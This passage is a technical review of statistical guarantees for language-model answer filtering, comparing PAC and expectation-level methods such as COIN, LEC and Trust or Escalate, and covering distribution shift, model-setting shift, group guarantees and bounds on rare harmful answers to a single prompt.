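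The formal version is a fixed-sequence test that goes from strict thresholds to loose ones, so it is valid at the full δ for a preset list of thresholds. Followed literally, it usually fails at the first threshold, because the strictest thresholds accept fewer than 29 answers unless many answers tie for the lowest uncertainty. The developer has to start at a threshold that accepts enough answers, and choose it in advance or on separate data.

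The practical version does not guarantee its stated confidence. Suppose the uncertainty score is useless and the error rate is slightly above the 10% limit at every threshold. Ten preset thresholds accept 100, 200 and so on up to 1,000 calibration answers. By a normal approximation, at least one of the ten passes for roughly 13% of calibration sets, although δ is 5%. A search that starts at the strictest threshold and stops at the first failure goes wrong only if that threshold passes, which has a probability of 2.4%.

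COIN's experiments used five language models on TriviaQA and CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice benchmark, with 100 random splits and δ = 0.05. The average test error stayed below the target, but as with SAFER, an average can't confirm a PAC claim.

On CommonsenseQA, with the model Vicuna-13B and a tolerance of 25%, a version of COIN with Hoeffding's bound retained 92% of the correct answers, 13 percentage points more than the Clopper–Pearson version. This is surprising because Hoeffding's bound is never lower than the Clopper–Pearson bound, so on the same data it can't accept more answers. The scoring probably explains the result. A trial scores zero whenever its test error exceeds the tolerance, and the Clopper–Pearson version's error is closer to the tolerance, so noise in the test set pushes more of its trials over the limit.

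### Two other ways to search

Lee and colleagues count an answer as correct if it entails the reference answer, meaning that the reference must be true if the answer is. This test accepts "The actor who plays Draco Malfoy is Tom Felton" when the reference gives his name as Thomas Andrew Felton, whereas exact matching would reject it.

The basic algorithm by Lee and colleagues finds the threshold by binary search. It starts with a threshold in the middle of the list, moves to a looser one after a pass and a stricter one after a failure, and tests each at δ/⌈log₂ n⌉. As with the earlier binary search for mass spectra, Bonferroni alone doesn't justify this division. Their proof applies the bound to the visited thresholds as if they were fixed, although they depend on earlier test results.

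The gap closes if the list of thresholds is fixed in advance and the true error rate never falls as the filter loosens. Suppose no unsafe threshold has passed yet. If a safe threshold fails, the search moves to stricter ones, which are all safe, so it can't certify an unsafe threshold after that. Otherwise, every safe threshold visited has passed and every unsafe one has failed, so the search path doesn't depend on the data. The first wrong certificate can therefore come only from one of the ⌈log₂ n⌉ thresholds on that path, and dividing δ among the tests keeps the chance of a wrong certificate to at most δ.

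Entailment labels require human work, so Lee and colleagues also developed a version that needs fewer of them. A classifier labels the remaining answers, and the bound accounts for answers that the classifier wrongly approves. At a tolerance of 25% and δ = 0.02, this version used three quarters of the human labels and accepted 73% of GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers, compared with 75% for the fully supervised version.

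*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) applies the same kind of filter to language models that judge which of two texts is better. The system accepts a verdict if the judge is confident enough and otherwise passes the pair to a stronger, more expensive judge. The error to control is disagreement with the human majority. Jung and colleagues use a fixed-sequence test, starting from the strictest threshold, instead of Bonferroni, which they considered too conservative for a long list of thresholds.

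They justify the choice by calling the risk "near-monotonic", and Jin and colleagues criticise the method for relying on that assumption. But fixed-sequence testing is valid without that assumption when the list is set in advance. A bump in the risk curve can end the scan early, which reduces the number of accepted verdicts but doesn't weaken the guarantee.

Jung and colleagues also measured how often individual calibration sets met the target. They ran 1,000 random splits on summaries of online posts, with 500 calibration examples, a target of 90% agreement and δ = 0.1. Their method met the target in 90.8% of runs and gave a verdict on 55.7% of pairs. A simpler rule chose the loosest threshold whose measured disagreement was below 10%. With GPT-4 as the only judge, it gave a verdict on 57.7% of pairs but met the target in only 47.5% of runs.

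The two systems also differ in their judges, since the cascade used cheaper models for more than half of its verdicts. Even so, the confidence level seems to have had very little downside here.

### LEC's rule

*LEC* (Wang, Aniri and colleagues, 2026) drops the confidence bound. It uses the loosest threshold for which the sum of (error − α) over the accepted calibration answers is at most −1, where error is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. With m accepted answers, this permits at most αm − 1 errors.

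The table compares the rules at α = 10% and δ = 0.05. With an assumed 1,000 calibration questions, the binary search runs ten tests, each at a level of 0.005.

| Rule | Errors allowed among 500 accepted answers | Fewest accepted answers that can pass | Intended guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEC | 49 | 10 | Average |
| Clopper–Pearson, one fixed threshold or a preset order | 38 | 29 | PAC |
| Clopper–Pearson with binary search | 33 | 51 | PAC |
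| Hoeffding, one fixed threshold | 22 | 150 | PAC |

LEC has the same limit as the usual expectation-level rule, so a fixed threshold whose true error rate is just above 10% would pass nearly half the time.

### The gain in accepted answers

Wang and colleagues tested LEC on 8,000 TriviaQA questions with eight language models of 3 to 70 billion parameters. They split the questions in half at random 500 times and measured uncertainty by how widely ten sampled answers varied in meaning. They also ran tests on CommonsenseQA and two sets of questions about images. The average error among accepted answers stayed below the target in all the single-model tests they report.

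They summarise the advantage over confidence bounds as 9% more correct answers accepted on TriviaQA, meaning 9 percentage points. The table gives the share of correct answers each method accepted at α = 5% for five of the eight models.

| Model | Clopper–Pearson | LEC | Gain in points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 23.8% | 27.1% | 3.3 | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.1% | 48.9% | 9.8 | 25% |
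| Qwen2.5-14B | 62.4% | 71.9% | 9.5 | 15% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 71.4% | 75.4% | 4.0 | 6% |
| LLaMA-3.1-70B | 99.4% | 100.0% | 0.6 | 1% |

The gain disappears once the tolerance α reaches 20%. From there upwards, both methods accept every correct answer from all eight models, because the models' overall error rates are already low enough. The gain is largest where the error rate rises slowly as the filter loosens, because a slightly higher limit then lets in many more answers.

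Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to confidence-bound methods being "overly conservative". That is fair for Hoeffding's bound, under which no threshold passed at α = 5% for four of the eight models. Clopper–Pearson and LEC each failed for only one model.

It is less fair for Clopper–Pearson, which has almost no slack at a fixed threshold. With Qwen2.5-3B and a tolerance of 10%, the average error was 9.87% for LEC and 8.78% for Clopper–Pearson, a gap of 1.1 points. Judging by the share of correct answers retained, the filter accepted roughly 1,900 of the 4,000 calibration answers. With that many answers and δ = 0.05 (the value in COIN), the confidence margin is also about 1.1 points. LEC's entire advantage over Clopper–Pearson in this case could therefore come from its weaker guarantee.

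An average error this close to the tolerance also suggests that many individual splits exceeded it. For example, LEC's average error on CommonsenseQA with the model OpenChat-3.5 was 4.97% at a tolerance of 5%. If the results were roughly symmetric around that average, close to half of the splits were above 5%.

### Where LEC's proof fails

At threshold t, each question adds g(t) to LEC's sum, where g(t) is 1 − α if the filter accepts a wrong answer, −α if it accepts a right one and 0 if it rejects the answer. The average error rate among accepted answers is at most α exactly when the expected value of g is at most zero for a new question at the threshold LEC chose.

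The proof in the appendix replaces this expected value with the expected average of g over the n calibration questions and the new one. This step would be correct if the threshold depended on all n + 1 questions in the same way, but LEC fits it to the calibration questions alone, so the new question is not interchangeable with them.

Conformal risk control handles the same difficulty by comparing the real threshold with an ideal one fitted to all n + 1 questions, but that argument works only if the loss is monotone. LEC's −1 makes its threshold at least as strict as the ideal one, but a stricter threshold can raise g. If LEC's threshold rejects a right answer that the ideal one would have accepted, g rises from −α to 0.

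The running sum over answers, sorted from least to most uncertain, shows the same problem. With α = 0.1, ten right answers bring the sum to −1, so a threshold set after the tenth answer passes. If the 11th answer is wrong, the sum rises to −0.1, and a threshold set there fails. Nine more right answers bring the sum back to −1, and a threshold set after them passes. LEC uses the last threshold that passes, which gives it many chances to benefit from a lucky run.

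The theorem is false as stated. For example, if the uncertainty score is unrelated to correctness and 12% of answers are wrong, then 12% of accepted answers are wrong at every threshold, so a guarantee of 10% can hold only if LEC always abstains. But with 500 calibration questions, the running sum reaches −1 at some point for about 65% of calibration sets, and LEC then accepts answers. If 20% of answers are wrong, this still happens for about 16% of calibration sets, and the error rate among accepted answers is twice the tolerance. Abstaining on the other calibration sets doesn't lower this rate, because it counts only accepted answers.

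Real uncertainty scores carry information, so the failure is usually much milder. If the score ranks answers well, the error rate crosses α once and steeply, and a single question hardly moves the threshold. LEC's good averages on thousands of questions are consistent with this. These results make LEC a reasonable heuristic when the calibration set is large and the score is informative, but it lacks the distribution-free guarantee claimed for it.

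LEC also has a version for two models, in which the second answers when the first is too uncertain. On CommonsenseQA at α = 5%, LEC accepted 20.3% of questions with Qwen2.5-3B alone and 33.9% with LLaMA-3.1-8B added. The proof for this version contains the same step. The problem could be worse here, because searching over pairs of thresholds gives more chances to find an error rate that is low by luck than searching along a single list.

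### Average guarantees without monotonicity

Angelopoulos and colleagues propose replacing each such loss with the largest loss at that threshold or any stricter one, but this makes the method useless here. The filter rejects everything at the strictest threshold, so g is 0 there for every question. A right answer would therefore count as 0 at every threshold instead of −α, and the sum could never reach −1.

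Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, analyses almost the same rule as LEC, with a limit of 0 instead of −1, and shows that its average guarantee depends on stability. The expected value of g is at most

β = 2 max(α, 1 − α) · E[K] / (n + 1),

where K is the largest number of places that the threshold moves in the sorted list when one question is left out. With a good ranking, K is usually small. The error rate among accepted answers can exceed α by up to β divided by the share of answers accepted. Angelopoulos leaves out this division in the corollary on accuracy, which makes the result look stronger for filters that reject a lot.

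He tested the idea on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, with 1,000 calibration images and a target accuracy of 90%. Without a correction, the rule's accuracy was slightly below 90%. He estimated β directly by resampling the calibration data and got 0.006. Lowering α by that amount brought the accuracy slightly above 90%. Learn Then Test with δ = 0.1 was more cautious, and its results varied more. The correction is small, but the estimate of β has no finite-sample proof, so the corrected rule has only an approximate guarantee.

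Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, give a correction that needs no estimate. For a preset list of N settings, i.i.d. questions and losses between 0 and 1, the expected loss exceeds α by at most

√( ln(2N) / (2n) ) + 1 / ( 2√( 2n ln(2N) ) ),

provided that the last setting on the list is safe. Adding α to g gives a loss between 0 and 1, and rejecting everything is a safe last setting, so the result applies to a rule almost identical to LEC's. Aldirawi and colleagues also prove that an excess of order √(log N / n) can really occur with this kind of rule, so a better proof could improve only the constants unless it made further assumptions.

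With 4,000 calibration questions and 100 thresholds, the correction is 2.8 percentage points per question. If the filter accepts half of the answers, that adds 5.6 points to the error rate among accepted answers. A Clopper–Pearson scan in a preset order needs a margin of about 1.1 points for 2,000 accepted answers at α = 10% and δ = 0.05. For this kind of filter, proving an average guarantee this way therefore takes a larger margin than a PAC guarantee, although the PAC guarantee usually needs the larger one. Much of the difference comes from Hoeffding's inequality. Aldirawi and colleagues also develop versions that use the measured variance.

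*A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Yu and Liu, 2026) starts from the same quantity as LEC but puts an upper confidence bound on its mean. It certifies a setting if this bound is at most zero, and the guarantee holds for any setting chosen from a preset grid, including pairs of thresholds. The certificate also puts a lower limit on the share of questions answered, so a system can't pass by rejecting nearly everything.

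Yu and Liu use the measured variance because a bound based only on the range of the loss becomes useless when the filter accepts few answers. If the filter accepts 1% of 10,000 calibration answers, Hoeffding's margin at δ = 0.05 is 1.2 percentage points averaged over all questions, which is equivalent to more than 100 points of error rate among the accepted answers. A variance-based margin at α = 10% would be about five points among the accepted answers, before any correction for the search.

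When each answer is either right or wrong, the Clopper–Pearson bound on accepted answers already adapts in this way. Yu and Liu's method is more useful when answers can be partly wrong, such as having one wrong claim out of four. In their tests on image tasks, its advantage depended on the data, and a simpler Hoeffding-based method did better on one segmentation benchmark.

A developer who wants to use LEC's threshold can still get a PAC guarantee for it by splitting the calibration data, choosing the threshold with LEC on one part and checking it on the other with a single Clopper–Pearson test at the full δ. LEC should run at a tolerance somewhat below α, because a threshold chosen right at the limit would usually fail the test.

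## What neither kind of guarantee covers

PAC and expectation-level guarantees both limit the failure rate, as measured by the developer's own test, on new questions that come from the same source as the calibration questions and go through the same procedure. A smaller δ makes the developer more confident about that rate, but it doesn't help if the user cares about something else.

### When the test accepts wrong answers

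The result of Quach and colleagues on stricter tests has a short proof. Suppose every answer that the strict test accepts is truly admissible. Any returned set that succeeds under the strict test also succeeds under the true one, so the true risk can't exceed the risk measured with the strict test. The drawback is larger answer sets or more abstention, because the strict test counts some admissible answers as failures.

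With a lenient test, the measured risk is instead lower than the true risk. Suppose a developer draws 20 answers per question, returns them all, and uses an automatic judge that never rejects a right answer but accepts 5% of wrong ones. For 15% of questions, all 20 answers are wrong. If the judge's mistakes are independent, it accepts at least one wrong answer on about 64% of these questions (1 − 0.95²⁰), which then count as successes. The measured risk is about 5.4%, although the true risk is 15%.

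With 500 calibration questions and α = 0.1, this procedure would pass about 99% of the time at δ = 0.05 and about 70% of the time at δ = 0.001. With 2,000 questions, it would nearly always pass at either δ.

A set needs only one accepted answer, so even if the judge errs on only 5% of answers, its mistakes add up as the sampling budget grows. In practice the effect is probably smaller, because a model often repeats the same wrong answer and the judge is likely to give it the same verdict each time. If the judge gave all 20 answers to a question the same verdict, the measured risk would be 14.3%.

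Real judges usually err in both directions, so the result on stricter tests doesn't apply to them. Quach and colleagues consider human verdicts the most reliable test, though often a costly one. A cheaper option is to have people check 300 fresh questions, once the thresholds are final, for cases that the judge counted as successes although the set contained no right answer. If they find none, the Clopper–Pearson bound limits such cases to 1.2% of questions, with 97.5% confidence. If the main calibration also used 97.5%, the true risk is then at most α plus 1.2 percentage points, with 95% confidence.

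The reference answers can also be wrong. *PAC Reasoning* (2025) lets a fast model answer some questions in place of a slower one that reasons at length, and measures errors against the slower model's answers. If the slower model is wrong on 20% of questions and the tolerance for disagreement is 5%, the combined system may be wrong on up to 25%.

### Changed questions

Suppose 90% of the calibration questions concern general knowledge, where the procedure fails 5% of the time, and 10% concern medicine, where it fails 35% of the time. The overall risk is 8%. If medical questions later make up 30%, the risk rises to 14% with the same model and thresholds. A larger calibration set would only make the estimate of the 8% more precise. It would also shrink the safety margin, which might have happened to cover part of the increase.

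*PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2021) handles this case. Its main assumption is that the distribution of correct answers to any given question stays the same, even if the mix of questions changes.

1. Give each calibration question a weight equal to its probability in the new source divided by its probability in the old one. Here medical questions get a weight of 3 and the others 0.78.
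2. Keep each question with probability w/b, where w is its weight and b is the largest possible weight. Here this keeps every medical question and about 26% of the others.
3. Apply the Clopper–Pearson bound to the questions that remain.

The remaining questions are an i.i.d. sample from the new source, so the usual proof applies. On average, the method keeps n/b of the n questions, or 167 of 500 in this example. At α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, at most ten of those 167 may fail (6.0%), compared with 7.6% of the full 500.

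The developer rarely knows the weights exactly. Park and colleagues also allow an interval for each weight and protect against the worst case within the intervals. The chance that an interval is wrong adds to δ. In their experiments on nine shifts in image data, the method met its error limit and the existing methods did not. Weighting cannot help with a type of question that never appears in the calibration source.

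If the shift is completely unknown, a useful guarantee of this kind is impossible. Qiu and colleagues prove that a procedure with a PAC guarantee for every such shift must include almost any possible answer with probability at least 1 − α − δ. For α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that probability is at least 85%. Reducing δ to 0.001 raises the minimum to 89.9%, so higher confidence makes the sets even less informative. They therefore settle for a guarantee whose confidence level approaches 1 − δ as the data grow.

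For language models, *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) estimates the weights from embeddings, which are numerical representations of a prompt's meaning. Under domain shift, it consistently achieved better coverage than standard conformal prediction on the MMLU benchmark's exam questions. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) instead uses a classifier that estimates which domain a question belongs to. Its guarantee depends on how accurate the classifier's probabilities are, which the developer has to check separately.

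### A changed model or changed settings

Weights correct only for a change in the mix of questions. If the developer updates the model or changes how it samples, the same question can have a different chance of failure.

In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) kept the questions and the trained models fixed and varied temperature and quantization. Lowering the temperature makes a model's probabilities more extreme, and raising it makes them more even. Quantization stores the model's weights at lower precision to save memory. They tested twelve combinations of these settings on eight small models, using tasks with a fixed list of answers. The table gives the average coverage, against a target of 90%, for models deployed with 4-bit weights and a temperature of 0.5.

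| Task | Calibrated with the deployment settings | Average over the other 11 settings | Worst of the other 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (hard exam questions) | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% |
| DBpedia-14 (topic labels) | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% |

In the multiple-choice example at the start, the calibrated threshold admitted every option with a probability of at least 0.17. Suppose a model gives three options probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.5, those probabilities become 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11, so the third option drops out of the set even if it is correct. The size of the effect varies, and some mismatches raise coverage above the target instead.

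A lower temperature can also keep the right answer from appearing among the samples at all. Suppose the answer is a single token, and at a temperature of 1 the model gives the right one a probability of 0.1 and a wrong one 0.9. Twenty draws will miss the right answer 12% of the time. At a temperature of 0.5, the right answer's probability falls to 0.012, and 20 draws will miss it 78% of the time.

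Doula and Mühlhäuser's simplest remedy is to calibrate under every setting that might be used and deploy the loosest resulting threshold. This restored the target coverage in nearly all cases but made the sets larger, and it protects only against the settings included in the calibration. The same remedy works for a PAC guarantee, but the developer would have to calibrate each setting at δ/12 to be confident about all twelve at once.

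After a model update, the developer can usually reuse the calibration questions and their reference answers by running the new model on the questions. This is valid only if those questions were not used to choose or train the new model.

### Groups of questions

The overall risk can be 10% even if a fifth of the questions fail 40% of the time, as long as the rest fail only 2.5% of the time. Someone who knew the overall risk with complete certainty still couldn't tell from it that the two groups differ.

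A bound on the average risk also limits how many inputs can have a high risk. Colombo applies Markov's inequality to the risk on individual inputs and finds that at most a share s of them can have a risk above α/s. (Colombo writes δ for s, although it is a share of inputs and not the confidence parameter.) With α = 0.1, at most 25% of questions can have a risk above 40%. The bound still allows a tenth of the questions to fail every time.

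If a PAC guarantee limits the overall risk, this statement holds for the developer's own calibration set with probability at least 1 − δ. A smaller δ raises that probability but does not change the 25% or the 40%.

Colombo also gives a bound based on V, the variance of the risk across inputs. At most a share s of inputs can have a risk above

α + √( V(1 − s)/s ).

If V is unknown, the developer has to assume its largest possible value, α(1 − α), and the bound is then never tighter than Markov's. Measuring V can tighten the bound. On Colombo's four data sets, with α = 0.05, the estimates of V were around 0.01. If that value were exact, at most 5% of inputs could have a risk above 49%, whereas Markov's inequality allows 5% of inputs to have a risk of 100%. But the guarantee needs a limit on the error in estimating V, and Colombo acknowledges that no finite data set can provide one without further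 assumptions.

A developer who knows the relevant groups in advance can calibrate each one separately. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) do this in *Conditional Performance Guarantee for Large Reasoning Models*, giving each group its own threshold in systems like the one in *PAC Reasoning*. They tested the method on ZebraLogic, logic puzzles grouped by difficulty, with a tolerance of 8% and δ = 0.05. With a single threshold for all groups and an uncertainty score computed from token probabilities, the average error was 6.0%, below the tolerance. But the error rate was much higher on the largest puzzles, and the reported gap, apparently the most by which any group exceeded the tolerance, was 10.3 percentage points.

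| Uncertainty score | Gap with one threshold | Gap with group thresholds | Tokens saved with one threshold | Tokens saved with group thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 10.3 points | 0 | 27.7% | 10.9% |
| Confidence the model states in words | 3.0 points | 0 | 5.0% | 8.5% |
| Router-based | 8.8 points | 0 | 34.5% | 34.3% |

Group thresholds removed the gap for all three scores. They eliminated more than half of the savings with the score from token probabilities, but almost none with the router-based score. With stated confidence, the savings rose, because a separate threshold can be looser for an easy group. Separate thresholds also leave less calibration data for each group, as in the earlier example where each of five topics had only 100 questions.

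These results are averages over 100 runs, so they don't test δ directly. The experiments also used a normal approximation instead of an exact bound. The guarantee applies to one group at a time, not to all groups together.

When no group labels exist, Huang and colleagues cluster the questions by uncertainty score. If the developer forms the clusters on separate data, the guarantee holds for each cluster. Using the same data for clustering and calibration adds an error that depends on how far the clusters are from the ideal ones, a distance the developer doesn't know. Either way, the clusters may not match the groups that users care about, such as patients with a particular disease.

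### Why single questions are out of reach

A guarantee for every question would make group labels unnecessary, but it is too demanding. Zeng and Jing (2025), in *A note on conditional PAC-efficient reasoning in large language model routing*, study a router that sends each question either to a fast model or to a slower expert model. They require that, for almost every question, at most a share α of calibration sets lead the router to use the fast model and exceed the permitted loss. They prove that this is equivalent to using the fast model with probability at most α on almost every question where its loss is too high.

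The theorem follows almost directly from the definition, and it places no restriction on questions that the fast model handles well. Zeng and Jing's remark that the guarantee "allows no acceleration" therefore needs a further argument, that the router can't distinguish these questions from the ones the fast model gets wrong. Suppose the fast model fails on a tiny set of questions that the calibration set almost certainly misses. The calibration data would look the same wherever that tiny set lay, so a router that has to be safe in every case must send nearly all questions to the expert. Huang and colleagues state the result in this stronger form.

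This argument requires no assumption about how questions relate to each other. A developer who assumes that similar questions have similar risks can do better, but the guarantee then depends on that assumption.

Zeng and Jing's alternative covers every group on a preset list that contains at least a share s of the questions. With probability at least 1 − δ, all of these groups meet the tolerance at once. The required margin is roughly proportional to 1/√(ns), so halving the minimum share s increases it about as much as halving the calibration set. A single question has a share close to zero, so its margin would be very large at any δ.

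### Repeated calibration and reused data

After m PAC calibrations, the probability that at least one of them led to an unsafe threshold is at most mδ, even if the calibration sets overlap. As in the weekly recalibration example, a smaller δ does help here if the developer knows m in advance and uses δ/m each time. If there is no planned end, no fixed δ is small enough, but the kth calibration can use δ/(k(k + 1)), because these values add up to δ. The limit on failures then gets steadily stricter. With 500 fresh questions each time, α = 0.1 and a total δ of 0.05, the hundredth calibration is allowed at most 22 failures, compared with 38 for a single calibration at the full δ.

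No choice of δ makes the guarantee valid if the developer has already used the calibration set for tuning. If the prompt contained all 500 calibration questions with their correct answers, the system would have no failures on them. The p-value at α = 0.1 would then be about 10⁻²³, small enough for any δ a developer might choose, even though the risk on new questions might not have improved at all.

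Ordinary tuning is a milder version of this. A developer reads the failed questions, rewrites the prompt and tests it again on the same questions. A Bonferroni correction for the number of prompts tried isn't enough, because the failures influenced what the developer wrote. Dividing δ among a fixed number of attempts is still valid if the developer learns only that each version failed and stops at the first one that passes, because the sequence of versions up to that point doesn't depend on the data.

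*PAC Reasoning* requires the developer to fix the models, the uncertainty score, the loss and the list of thresholds before calibration. It also warns about resampling. Its method draws questions repeatedly from the calibration pool to save calls to the slower model, but drawing the same question twice adds no new observation. With 500 questions and an error rate of 10%, the margin at δ = 0.05 is about 2.2 percentage points. A developer who treated 5,000 draws from the pool as independent questions would get 0.7 points, which is far too small.

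### Rare failures on one prompt

Some users need to know how often a model gives a harmful answer to one particular prompt. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* addresses this problem with Clopper–Pearson bounds on repeated answers.

The experiments used requests for dangerous or illegal information, with a budget of 1,000 tokens for each combination of settings. In the reported tables, ordinary sampling never produced a harmful answer, so the lower limit on the probability of harm was always zero. The upper limits at 95% confidence ranged from 3.8% to 28.4%, which correspond to only about 95 and 11 sampled answers by the formula for zero failures.

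A lower limit of zero is correct when a sample contains no harmful answers, because the model may never give one. A smaller δ leaves the lower limit at zero and raises the upper limit. With 95 harmless answers, the upper limit is 3.8% at δ = 0.05 and 7.7% at δ = 0.001. Only more harmless answers would lower it at a given δ, and an upper limit of one in a million at 95% confidence would take about 3.7 million of them.

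The paper's own method finds a positive lower limit on the probability of a harmful answer without relying on chance, so the limit has no δ. A model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and an answer's probability is the product of its token probabilities. The method searches the tree of possible continuations, guided by patterns in the model's internal activations that accompany harmful text, and adds up the probabilities of the harmful answers it finds. These are only some of the harmful answers, so the sum is a lower limit. For one request to Llama 3.2 3B at a temperature of 1, it was about 4 × 10⁻⁷, or at least 0.4 harmful answers per million on average.

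This limit still depends on the test for harm. For most of the prompts, that test was a short list of forbidden words, so a warning that mentions one of them would count as harmful.

Calibration across questions limits only the average risk, so it can miss a single dangerous prompt. Suppose one prompt in 100,000 gets a harmful answer 30% of the time. It adds only 0.0003 percentage points to the average risk, and a calibration set of 500 questions will almost certainly not include it. Sampling that prompt 100 times would reveal the problem but provide no information about the other prompts.

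A developer could test many prompts separately, but this would require many answers. To show with 95% confidence that all 1,000 prompts in a set have a harm probability of at most 1%, the developer would need about 990 answers per prompt, none of them harmful, or nearly a million in total. The result would cover only those 1,000 prompts, and someone who wants a harmful answer could write a different one.
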